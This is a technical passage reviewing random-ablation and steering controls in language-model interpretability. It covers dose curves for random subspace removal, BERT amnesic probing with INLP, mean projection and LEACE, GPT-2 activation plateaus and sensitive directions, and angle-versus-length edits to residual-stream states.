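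The experiments in *Many Are My Names* also changed the text by injecting random directions, so they don't show what removing the same directions would do.

### Where the calculation is too simple

The 20-cut calculation overestimates the damage because it assumes that layers write nothing back. At one early layer, Guda rotated the part of the state that varies most between prompts, a subspace of only a few dimensions, by more than 90 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within 2 degrees of its original orientation in all seven dense models. Recovery was weaker in models that route each token through a few specialised blocks, and in one of these the error remained near 30 degrees on varied prompts. Later layers can often rebuild what one cut destroys, but they have less chance to when a researcher cuts again after every layer.

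The calculation also treats the rest of the state as featureless. In real models, much of the state is the common component, so with a fixed subspace, much of the crosstalk is the same for every token and acts as a constant offset rather than as noise. The amount of energy removed also does not determine the damage. SliceGPT, a 2024 method for shrinking models, deletes the lowest-energy directions. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this choice because later layers amplify some errors and damp others.

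Vardhan and Teja's main experiment shows that amplification can be large. Removing a random subspace and then rescaling the state to its old length is the same as turning the state towards a random perpendicular direction. They turned the state this way by a fixed distance, for every token at each of eight consecutive layers of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a residual stream 1,024 wide. This is the closest available measurement to fresh cuts at many layers. In the table below, the second column converts each distance into the random cut that causes the same turn, assuming a state of length 20 (typical lengths were 15 to 25). The third column gives the ratio that the calculation predicts for a feature with m = 3.2 after eight fresh cuts.

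| Distance per layer | Equivalent random cut per layer | Predicted ratio | Measured rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 22 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1% | 11 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 6% | 3.9 | 3.76 |
| 10 | 23% | 1.2 | 7.06 |

The intact model's cross-entropy was 4.11. In the last row it reaches 11.2, which is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. The calculation correctly predicts this collapse. It also predicts almost no harm from eight cuts of 1 percent, but there the measured cross-entropy rose by 0.98, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7.

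The errors grew as they passed through the network. Eight independent turns of distance 5 would add up to about 14 if the layers passed them on unchanged. The measured distance from the intact state was 35.9 at the last of the eight layers and 123.8 at the end of the model. Some of the later growth occurs because states usually get longer with depth. Part of the damage passes through attention, which is not linear. When Vardhan and Teja put the intact model's attention outputs back into the disturbed model, 28.4 percent of the loss increase disappeared. Even so, at distance 5 the model still preferred the grammatical verb form in 87.9 percent of sentence pairs, compared with 89.5 percent before the disturbance.

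### Removing more and more directions

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed random subspaces of increasing rank at one layer of small models trained on artificial tasks. In the parity task, the model reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are currently open. A four-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream lost 3.8 percent of its accuracy above chance on the bracket task after the removal of 32 random directions, and 58.6 percent after the removal of 100. On the parity task it lost almost none, even with nearly 100 directions removed.

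The pattern fits the calculation. For m = 3.2, removing 32 of 128 directions gives a ratio of 5.5, and removing 100 gives 1.7. Parity has two answers, which can lie far apart in the state. The bracket count has eleven, so neighbouring counts probably lie closer together and their difference has a smaller m. Larger models gave similar results. In Pythia-160M, removing 256 of the 768 dimensions lowered performance on brackets by 41.8 percent, while removing up to 256 lowered performance on parity by 2.4 percent. Architecture also matters, because two recurrent networks lost 28 and 14 percent on brackets with only 32 directions removed.

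In a narrower model, damage begins when fewer directions are removed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses a 64-dimensional residual stream, so eight directions make up an eighth of the width. When only a few directions were removed, random ones had a much larger effect than the ones under study. Removing all 64 sets the whole stream to zero, so the choice of directions no longer matters.

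The evidence for full-sized language models concerns next-token prediction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports large random removals in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, matched in length to the removal of another set of directions. After these random removals, the original top token stayed first in only 5 to 13 percent of documents, and its median rank fell to 57 in the smaller model and 1,110 in the larger. The same paper describes earlier work by Cancedda, who filtered the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models after one layer at a time, used random subspaces of equal rank for comparison, and measured loss rather than generated text.

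### How small errors compound in generated text

A language model generates each token from the text so far, including any errors it has already made, so one error can lead to more. If each token has a probability ε of being an error from which the text does not recover, and these errors are independent, a text of T tokens stays intact with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. At 1 percent per token, about 61 percent of 50-token texts stay intact, but only 13 percent of 200-token texts do. At 0.1 percent per token, 82 percent of the 200-token texts would stay intact. An ablation can therefore seem safe in short replies but break most long ones.

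A changed token that only rewords the reply does not count as this kind of error, so ε is lower than the rate at which tokens change. Real errors are also not independent, because once text starts looping, each repetition makes another more likely.

Compounding and the steep rise in misreadings between one fresh cut and five together suggest that text should go from readable to broken over a fairly narrow range of ranks. Nobody appears to have tested this, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have removed random subspaces of increasing rank from a chat model and scored the text it then wrote.

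The closest measurement is also Guda's, and it covers only one low rank, 12. In ten chat models, Guda drew a random subspace of that rank and applied a fixed random rotation inside it at every generation step, about 70 percent of the way through the layers. Most replies stayed nearly the same as the intact model's, and 2.1 percent were degenerate or incoherent. If the replies were 200 tokens long, that would be about one fatal error per 10,000 tokens. The calculation also predicts little damage, because 12 directions hold only 0.3 percent of the squared length in a stream 4,096 wide. Rotating that part moves the state about 1.4 times as far as removing it would, which gives a noise of 0.12 against a signal of 5.

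Guda also rotated larger parts of the state, though not random ones. One set of 33 to 51 high-variance directions held 23 to 31 percent of the energy in the part of the state that covers nearly all directions. Rotating it made 9.0 percent of replies fail, and most of the failures came from two models that were unstable even without an edit. A single layer can therefore lose the structure of about a quarter of the state's energy at every step while most replies remain coherent, which roughly matches the calculation for one large cut. Cuts of that size at every layer have not been tested on generated text. The calculation predicts that they would cause collapse if the subspaces are fresh.

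## Removing grammatical information from BERT

The random control in the BERT study by Elazar and colleagues also shows how much random removal one model can tolerate. A model's states can contain information that the model never uses, so a trained classifier, or probe, may accurately read a property such as part of speech from those states even if the model doesn't use it. Earlier researchers had often taken high probe accuracy as a sign that the model used the property. Elazar and colleagues instead tested for use by counting how often BERT still predicted the right word after each removal.

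BERT predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, and the version in this study has 768-dimensional states. In the masked setting, a placeholder replaces the word, and BERT correctly infers it from context 57 percent of the time. In the unmasked setting, the word stays in the input, so the task is close to copying and accuracy is 94 percent. In the main experiments, the removal happens once, after the last layer and just before the step that turns the state into word probabilities.

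The study covers six properties of each word. Coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb, has 12 values, and fine part of speech has 45. The dependency label, which gives the word's grammatical role, such as subject, has 41 values, and named-entity type has 19. The last two properties are whether a phrase starts at the word and whether one ends there.

### Iterative nullspace projection

To find the directions, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated classifier procedure from *Null It Out*. In each round, the classifier has one weight vector for each value of the property, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix W. The projection removes the state's component in the subspace spanned by the rows. The remainder lies in the nullspace of W, the set of vectors whose dot product with every row is zero, so this classifier can no longer distinguish between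 states. The next classifier has to use directions that haven't been removed. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new classifier scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common value.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because many directions carry part of the same property. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with gender in word embeddings. After they removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "she" and "he", a linear classifier still predicted gender with 80.7 percent accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier was at chance, but a small neural network still predicted gender with 85 percent accuracy, because INLP removes only information that linear classifiers can use.

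Each round removes up to one direction per value, so removing a property with many values can take out far more directions. Dependency labels have 41 values and took 18 rounds, which makes 738 directions, almost the whole width of the state. Phrase starts also took 18 rounds but have only two values, which makes 36 directions.

### Random removal as a dose curve

The table lists the results for the unmasked setting from the smallest cut to the largest. The last column shows the results of a second control, which restores the property.

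| Property | Directions removed | Share of width | Accuracy before (%) | After random removal | After targeted removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase end | 22 | 3% | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 5% | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Named entities | 133 | 17% | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 34% | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
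| Fine part of speech | 585 | 76% | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Dependency labels | 738 | 96% | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |

Removing a random third of all directions lowers accuracy by only 4.5 points. Removing three quarters lowers it by 38 points, and removing 96 percent lowers it by 82. The masked results follow a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from 57.0 to 54.6 percent when 240 random directions are removed and to 24.7 percent when 675 are removed. For dependency labels, the masked control used 820 random directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in the state. Removing that many deletes the whole state, so BERT gives the same answer for every word and is right 4.67 percent of the time. The targeted removal also scored 4.67 percent, so at this size the comparison provides no information about dependency labels.

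This curve fits the k/d calculation, in which the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to √((1 − k/d)/(k/d)). That factor is 5.8 for the smallest cut in the table, 1.4 for 264 directions, 0.56 for 585 and 0.20 for 738. BERT tolerates the 264-direction cut, which suggests that its states identify the word by a wide margin, as expected when the word is in the input. The cut is also made only once, after the last layer, so no later layers can amplify the error.

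Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, part of speech and named entities, because removing these did more harm than removing random directions. They find no such evidence for phrase boundaries, whose removal slightly improved unmasked accuracy. The evidence is stronger for coarse part of speech than for dependency labels. Removing random directions accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost for dependency labels, but only 4.5 of the 32 lost for coarse part of speech, so most of the latter loss depends on which directions were removed.

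BERT's errors support the result for coarse part of speech. In the masked setting, accuracy on determiners such as "the" was 82.3 percent before removal, 83.5 after random removal and 16.6 after targeted removal. For conjunctions, the figures were 78.0, 72.9 and 4.3 percent. Accuracy on nouns fell much less, from 42.9 to 34.3 percent, and random removal alone lowered it to 38.9. After targeted removal, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number it replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. A model without information about word classes should make this kind of mistake, and random removal did not lower accuracy on function words nearly as much.

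### Giving the property back

The random control tests whether the number of directions removed explains the drop in accuracy. A removal can pass that test and still delete something other than the property, such as a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they attached a vector of 32 numbers encoding the word's true label to each ablated state and retrained the output layer with the rest of the model frozen. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property may be enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the removal also deleted something else.

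Accuracy recovered for most properties. It often rose above its original level because retraining with labels adds three to four points even when nothing has been removed. For dependency labels, accuracy reached only 73.8 percent in the unmasked setting and 20.5 percent in the masked setting, where it was originally 57.0 percent. Removing dependency labels clearly destroyed other information too, which Elazar and colleagues attribute partly to the large number of directions removed.

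Retraining makes this test lenient, so a failure to recover accuracy is more informative than a recovery. A dependency label has only 41 possible values, so the label alone cannot identify the right word three times out of four. Much of the recovered accuracy must come from information about the word that remained in the ablated state and that the retrained output layer learned to use.

The 2025 replication by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues has the same problem in a stronger form. To attach the labels, they had to change the output layer. Removing 41 directions left accuracy at 0.24 percent with the changed layer and 79.5 percent with the normal one. Retraining with the true labels then raised accuracy from 0.24 to 96.8 percent, but most of this gain probably came from repairing the output layer. Retraining with shuffled labels would show how much the true labels contribute.

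### What else the removal takes

Critics of INLP argue that its later rounds have little to do with the property being removed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the gender experiments with a method that needs to remove only one direction, where INLP needs 10 to 15 rounds. INLP had unexpectedly raised the correlation between word-embedding similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Removing the single direction left the correlation at 0.373, but then removing random directions as well produced the same improvement as INLP. The improvement therefore came from removing many directions rather than from removing gender. Because random removal can improve a score, an improvement does not prove that a method removed only the intended property.

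A second criticism is that a classifier, or probe, may rely partly on features that merely correlate with the property it is trained to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that, under certain conditions, this will happen even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. For example, sentences with words like "no" and "never" often contradict the sentence before them, so a probe for negation may also pick up on contradiction. Removing the probe's direction would then damage the model's ability to detect contradictions.

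To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on data in which the unwanted property never varied, so it could not help them predict the label. Removing it should therefore not have lowered their accuracy. But on the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance whenever the property and the task label were correlated in the data used for removal. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60 percent. A random control would not detect this error, because random directions rarely line up with the correlated feature. Adding the property back could detect it in principle, because a negation label does not restore information about contradiction.

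Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that such criticism rests on models fine-tuned for a particular task and on linear removal only. They tested BERT without fine-tuning on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". Separate probes measured completeness C (how thoroughly an edit changes the number of "boy") and selectivity S (how little it changes the number of "keys"). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

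R = 2CS/(C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its R is zero. No method was reliable at every layer. Methods that remove a property were far less reliable than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural. Canby and colleagues defend testing a model by editing its states, but their results add to the doubts about removal.

### Mean projection and LEACE

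Two later methods remove far fewer directions because they use the average state for each value of the property instead of a series of classifiers. Mean projection, by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, removes the direction between the two averages when the property has two values. For a property with more than two values, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues remove one direction per value, from the average of all other states to the average for that value.

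Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain why this works in *LEACE*. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the property. If the property has c values, the differences between the averages span at most c − 1 dimensions, so removing those dimensions is enough. For 18 part-of-speech tags, their method lowered the rank of BERT's states by 17, while twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360 and still left some of the information readable.

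Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), also moves the states as little as possible:

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

μ is the average state. The matrix W (not the classifier matrix above) rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the subspace in which the averages differ after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main method.

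An example shows how LEACE differs from mean projection. Suppose a state has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The first entry has different averages for nouns and verbs, while the second has the same average for both. Mean projection turns the state (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE replaces the first entry with the best linear guess from the second, 0.8 × 2, and gives (1.6, 2). The new first entry depends only on the second, so its average is the same for nouns and verbs, but LEACE moves the state only 1.4 units, compared with 3 for mean projection.

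The removal method can change which layer appears most important. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP had removed nearly half the dimensions of the hidden state, so its result may only show that BERT is most sensitive to losing many dimensions at layer 6.

### The 2025 repeat

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing for three of the properties with all three methods, and reported the average cosine between each state and its ablated version. When a method subtracts perpendicular components, as INLP and mean projection do, the share of energy it removes is about 1 minus the squared cosine. For 240 random directions, the k/d rule predicts a cosine of √(1 − 240/768), or 0.83, which matches the measured value. The table gives the energy shares calculated this way for the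 unmasked setting.

| Method and property | Directions | Energy share, targeted | Energy share, random | Accuracy, targeted (%) | Accuracy, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, dependency labels | 779 | 90% | 100% | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| INLP, fine part of speech | 765 | 86% | 100% | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| INLP, coarse part of speech | 240 | 36% | 31% | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection, dependency labels | 41 | 31% | 6% | 79.5 | 94.0 |
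| Mean projection, fine part of speech | 45 | 36% | 8% | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Mean projection, coarse part of speech | 12 | 17% | 2% | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish that BERT uses either property. For fine part of speech, this reverses the original result. INLP removed 765 directions for that property in their study, up from 585 in the original, a difference they attribute to random factors in training the classifiers. Those 180 extra directions fall on the steep part of the dose curve and are enough to lower the random control from 56.5 percent to 4.9 percent.

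The random control also removed more of the state than the INLP removal it was meant to match. The state has only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions deletes all of it. The INLP directions overlapped, and removing them left about a tenth of the squared length. For fine part of speech, the random removal left only three dimensions, while INLP again left far more of the state. The greater damage from the random removals therefore doesn't show that BERT doesn't need these properties. Researchers who match by rank should count independent directions, not classifier weights.

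Mean projection had the opposite mismatch. The targeted removals took about 5 to 9 times as much of the squared length as the random ones, so the random control was far too mild. LEACE did less damage than mean projection, leaving accuracy at 86.8, 71.0 and 90.2 percent for the three properties in the same order. Its random controls were just as mild, though, leaving accuracy between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. Part of LEACE's advantage over mean projection may come from keeping the average state instead of setting components to zero.

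The INLP controls allow a fairer comparison because they remove about as much of the squared length as mean projection does. For dependency labels, mean projection removed 31 percent of the squared length and lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, while removing 240 random directions took out the same share and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. For fine part of speech, mean projection removed 36 percent and lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, while the 264 random directions in the original study removed about 34 percent and lowered it by 4.5 points. The direction-specific effect remains, although it is smaller than in the comparison with the rank-matched control. These figures come from single runs, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that other runs gave similar results. A usage-matched control would be stricter, because the 240 random directions spread the removal over many directions that BERT may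 hardly use.

### From filling in words to predicting the next one

These experiments test BERT's predictions rather than generated text, so its errors cannot compound. With a third of its directions removed, BERT lost 4.5 points of accuracy, or about one extra error in every 22 words. Errors at that rate could do far more harm in a long generated reply.

Belrose and colleagues applied the method to models that predict the next token, though they also scored them on existing text. In seven LLaMA and Pythia models, they removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, but not from the residual stream itself. As a control, they removed a random subspace of equal rank, the same one at every layer. The scores are in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Random removal left the scores of all three LLaMA models unchanged to two decimals and did the most harm to the smallest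 model, Pythia-160M, whose score rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Removing part of speech with LEACE raised the score of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 and that of Pythia-6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57. They also state that applying INLP at several layers turns a transformer's output into gibberish.

They take the large increases as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. But a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would score 2.66 on the Pythia data, and three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the removal must have damaged these models in other ways too. The random control could not reveal this because it left the models almost intact.

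## Pushing GPT-2 equally far in different directions

Researchers who compare a targeted removal with a random one assume that random directions are a fair baseline for the directions a model uses. In 2024, several researchers tested this assumption on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. They pushed states along a direction instead of removing components, because they could set the length of a push and so compare two directions at exactly the same distance.

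### Reconstruction errors and random errors

The work began with a question about sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each stands for one concept. The rewritten state never matches the original exactly, and Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, asked whether the error is as harmless as its size suggests.

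Gurnee replaced the original states with the autoencoder's rewritten versions at one layer of the residual stream at a time, for every token in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. As a control, Gurnee replaced each state with a random point as far from it as the rewritten state was. The autoencoder's error caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random error, depending on the layer, and raised cross-entropy by two to four times as much.

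Autoencoders tend to produce states that are too short, but this did not cause the gap, because shortening the original states by the same amount barely changed the predictions. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the state of only one token, so it did not depend on errors accumulating across the text. But compared with 500 random errors at a single token, many reconstructions did about as much harm as the average random error, and many others did far more.

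The result could mean that autoencoders systematically lose something the model needs. Gurnee also offered a more mundane explanation. Suppose that real states lie in 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the other 500 barely affect the model's output. A random error has on average half its squared length in the dimensions that matter, while an autoencoder trained on real states would make most of its errors there. For very small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length, so the autoencoder's error would raise it about twice as much as a random error of the same length. A ratio of 4.5 would require that only about 22 percent of the dimensions matter.

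One commenter on the post thought this was the full answer. But random errors are not mild everywhere in the model. A replication reported in the comments found that random errors in the output of GPT-2's first attention layer changed predictions a great deal.

### Plateaus around real states

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) starts from a theory of how models store features. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little noise to the readings of others. Such a model should have a way to suppress small deviations, or the noise would grow from layer to layer.

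To look for such error correction, they ran GPT-2 on texts of 10 tokens and changed the last token's state at the input to the second layer. In one version, they turned the state towards a random target while keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence at the output barely changed until the turn reached about 40 degrees, and then it rose quickly. They call the flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from a synthetic state, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real states, the output began to change immediately.

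Turning a state by 40 degrees moves it by 68 percent of its length. Removing k random directions out of d turns a state by an angle θ with cos²θ = 1 − k/d, so a 40-degree turn would require removing about 317 of GPT-2's 768 directions. This suggests that one large random removal, at one early layer and one token, could leave the next prediction almost unchanged. But when Vardhan and Teja turned states at eight layers in a row, even their smallest turns, of about 3 degrees each, did measurable harm.

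Plateaus also appear along the path between two real inputs. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 follow-up, reports that predictions hardly change along most of this path but switch suddenly somewhere in the middle. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that the stable regions are much larger than the regions in which a model's feed-forward blocks act as a linear function. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the push and the measurement. This fits gradual correction by later layers, and it implies that an edit near the end of the model is corrected less.

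Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the explanation may be trivial, because GPT-2 may simply behave strangely when given unnatural states. Later work confirms that models respond differently to real and synthetic states. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus like those of real states around synthetic states assembled from autoencoder features. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that the layers draw real states towards distinct basins, between which steering can move them, and that this pull distinguishes real states from synthetic ones with a similar distribution. A synthetic state with the right mean and covariance is therefore a poor substitute for a real one.

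Heimersheim and Mendel also expected some directions to leave the plateau sooner than others. They estimated that two real states differ in a couple of hundred features. If a push of length 30 towards another real state is spread evenly over 200 perpendicular features, it changes each by 30/√200, or 2.1. A random push of the same length changes a typical feature by 30/√768, or 1.1. If the model suppresses changes below 1.5, it would suppress most of the random push but not the push towards a real state. The difference may be small, though, because in a dictionary of 20,000 features either push would by chance change more than a thousand other features by more than 1.5.

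In the examples Heimersheim and Mendel plotted, pushes towards other real states changed the output sooner than pushes towards synthetic ones. The distance at which KL divergence passed 0.5 distinguished the two kinds reasonably well. Heimersheim and Mendel rejected a third kind, isotropic pushes, as a baseline. These favour no direction and changed the output much less than the other two.

### Random directions that resemble real ones

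Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. Pushing a state x towards a target t also removes part of x:

x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt

At α = 0.3, the state has lost 30 percent of its original contents, whatever the target. Pushing along an autoencoder feature causes no such loss, so the two are not comparable. Lee and Heimersheim propose a fairer baseline, the difference between two states unrelated to x.

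They compared five kinds of direction by pushing GPT-2's states at the input to layer 6, for each of about 2 million tokens. The pushes had lengths of up to 101. For comparison, two real states at this layer are 81.6 apart on average. As before, the synthetic states in the table have the same mean and covariance as real ones.

| Direction | Removes part of the original state | Average KL divergence |
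|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | no | smallest |
| Between two unrelated synthetic states | no | larger than isotropic |
| Between two unrelated real states | no | almost the same as for two synthetic states |
| From the original to a synthetic state | yes | larger than between two synthetic states |
| From the original to a real state | yes | largest |

To draw a synthetic state, a researcher samples a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers and computes μ + Az, where μ is the average real state and A is a matrix for which AAᵀ equals the covariance matrix Σ of the real states. Subtracting one synthetic state from another cancels μ, so the resulting direction varies as real states do but leaves out their average, and with it most of the common component. Researchers therefore cannot use this baseline to learn what happens when an edit damages the common component.

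The advantage of such directions over isotropic ones follows from how a model responds to small pushes. For a small push δ, the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. The averages over many pushes of length ε are

isotropic: (ε²/2) · tr(F)/d

covariance-matched: (ε²/2) · tr(FΣ)/tr(Σ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The isotropic average gives every direction the same weight, while the covariance-matched average weights each direction by how much real states vary along it. If sensitivity had nothing to do with variation, the two would be equal. Suppose instead that 100 of 768 directions account for 80 percent of the variation and have a sensitivity of 5, while the other 668 have a sensitivity of 0.5. The average sensitivity is then 1.1 for isotropic pushes and 4.1 for covariance-matched ones.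 A gap of almost four to one could therefore arise without anything unusual about the directions under study.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison using the new baseline. At layer 6, the autoencoder's errors did about as much harm as covariance-matched pushes of the same length. At other layers, the match was also generally closer than with the original baseline, though it varied considerably. Much of the original anomaly therefore arose because the control was mild.

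The evidence for sensitive directions also weakened. When the pushes no longer removed part of the original state, real and synthetic directions had almost the same effect. Lee and Heimersheim infer that this removal had influenced the earlier result, but it is unclear how, because both of the pushes compared earlier had included it. Heimersheim has since added a note to the first report expressing less confidence in the finding.

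The flaw matters for ablation because ablation removes something the state contains, as well as moving the state. Lee and Heimersheim connect this flaw with an observation by Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, that removing an active feature affects a model far more than doubling it. A control that only adds a random vector therefore doesn't reproduce everything an ablation does, even if both move the state equally far.

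### Features against the stricter baseline

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed states along autoencoder features that were not active in the text. Features from all three types of autoencoder they tested changed the predictions more than isotropic directions did. The comparison with covariance-matched directions depended on the autoencoder. Features from autoencoders that use fewer features per state had larger effects, and some features had smaller effects than the covariance-matched directions.

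The weakest features came from an autoencoder trained end to end, which rewards it for preserving the model's predictions. One would expect such training to select the features that matter most for predictions. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these features are more isotropic than the others, which would reduce their effect just as it does for random directions.

An isotropic control is therefore a weak test. Suppose that removing a proposed refusal direction stops a chat model from refusing, while removing isotropic random directions changes nothing. That is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but not yet that the direction is specifically connected with refusal. Removing an unrelated direction, such as the difference between the model's states for a recipe and a football report, might disrupt refusals too. A covariance-matched control, which is a simple form of usage-matched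 control, tests for this by sampling directions along which the model's states actually vary.

Covariance matching assumes that a model is more sensitive to directions along which its states vary more, but a model may depend heavily on a direction along which its states hardly vary. The results above are averages over many tokens, and the advantage over isotropic directions was less clear in the individual cases that Lee and Heimersheim examined. All three GPT-2 studies measured changes in predictions rather than generated text, so none shows whether a covariance-matched removal would cause fluency collapse.

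### Turning a state and changing its length

Two pushes of equal length can also differ in whether they change the state's direction or its length. Vardhan and Teja compared the two in Pythia-410M by turning states and, separately, lengthening or shortening them by the same distances. For example, multiplying a state of length 20 by 0.75 or 1.25 moves it by 5.

At a distance of 1, scaling raised the cross-entropy by only 0.009, and turning raised it 43 times as much. At a distance of 20, turning raised it only 1.4 times as much as scaling did, probably because predictions cannot get much worse than guessing. On the test of verb forms, scaling by a distance of 5 cut accuracy by 20 percentage points, while turning by the same distance hardly affected it. A control matched on distance can therefore look too mild on one measure and too harsh on another.

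Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated angle from length in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They turned every token's state towards a concept direction s, such as positive sentiment, at one layer three quarters of the way through the model:

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

Here r is the state's original length, and v is the unit vector along the part of the state perpendicular to s. The number γ sets the cosine between the new state and s, and β multiplies the length. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the intact model's. The angles are for a state that starts perpendicular to s.

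| γ | Turn | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

A 30-degree turn multiplied perplexity by 8 here, though it would be well within the plateau in GPT-2. The GPT-2 experiment changed one token near the start of the model, while this one turned every token towards the same concept with only a quarter of the layers left to correct the error. So 40 degrees is not a safe limit for edits in general.

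After a large turn, lengthening the state by 20 percent almost halved perplexity but changed the steering's measured success by only about 1 percentage point. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state leaves more room for information other than the concept. But normalisation fixes only the length of each block's input, so what later blocks add is smaller relative to a longer state in the stream. Perplexity may therefore fall because lengthening weakens the effect of what later blocks add in response to a distorted state.

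They also tested whether direction matters when angle and length are equal. They turned each steered state by a further 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), keeping its length and its cosine with s fixed. Random turns multiplied perplexity by 1.15 to 1.21, and turns along the directions in which states vary most multiplied it by 1.32 to 1.43. The comparison covers only two directions of each kind, but it agrees with the GPT-2 result that isotropic directions are a mild control.

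In both 2026 studies, the information a linear classifier could read was mainly in a state's direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier identified sentiment with 92.5 percent accuracy from the full state, 92.4 percent from its direction and 53.4 percent from its length, where guessing gives about 50. For part of speech in Pythia-410M, Vardhan and Teja obtained 82.3 percent from the full state, 81.6 percent from its direction and 29.7 percent from its length, where guessing gives 16.7. But both studies found that changing the length can affect how the model uses this information.

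The role of normalisation is less clear. Turning also did far more harm than scaling in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, which use LayerNorm, but scaling did more harm in TinyLlama, the only RMSNorm model that Vardhan and Teja tested. Aparin and Gaintseva's results suggest that RMSNorm alone is unlikely to explain this difference. At γ = 0.1, a turn that moved states by about 10 percent of their length raised perplexity by 10 percent, while lengthening them by a further 20 percent added only about 2 percent. However, Aparin and Gaintseva edited one layer rather than eight and turned states towards a concept rather than in a random direction, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

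The placement of normalisation can also affect how far a push of fixed length turns a state. Across texts, the length of the last prompt token's state varied by 53 percent of its average in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 6 to 9 percent in the Llama and Qwen models, so the same push turns some of Gemma's states much further than others. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the wider variation to Gemma's design, which normalises the output of each block as well as its input. Length alone still carried almost no information about the concepts.

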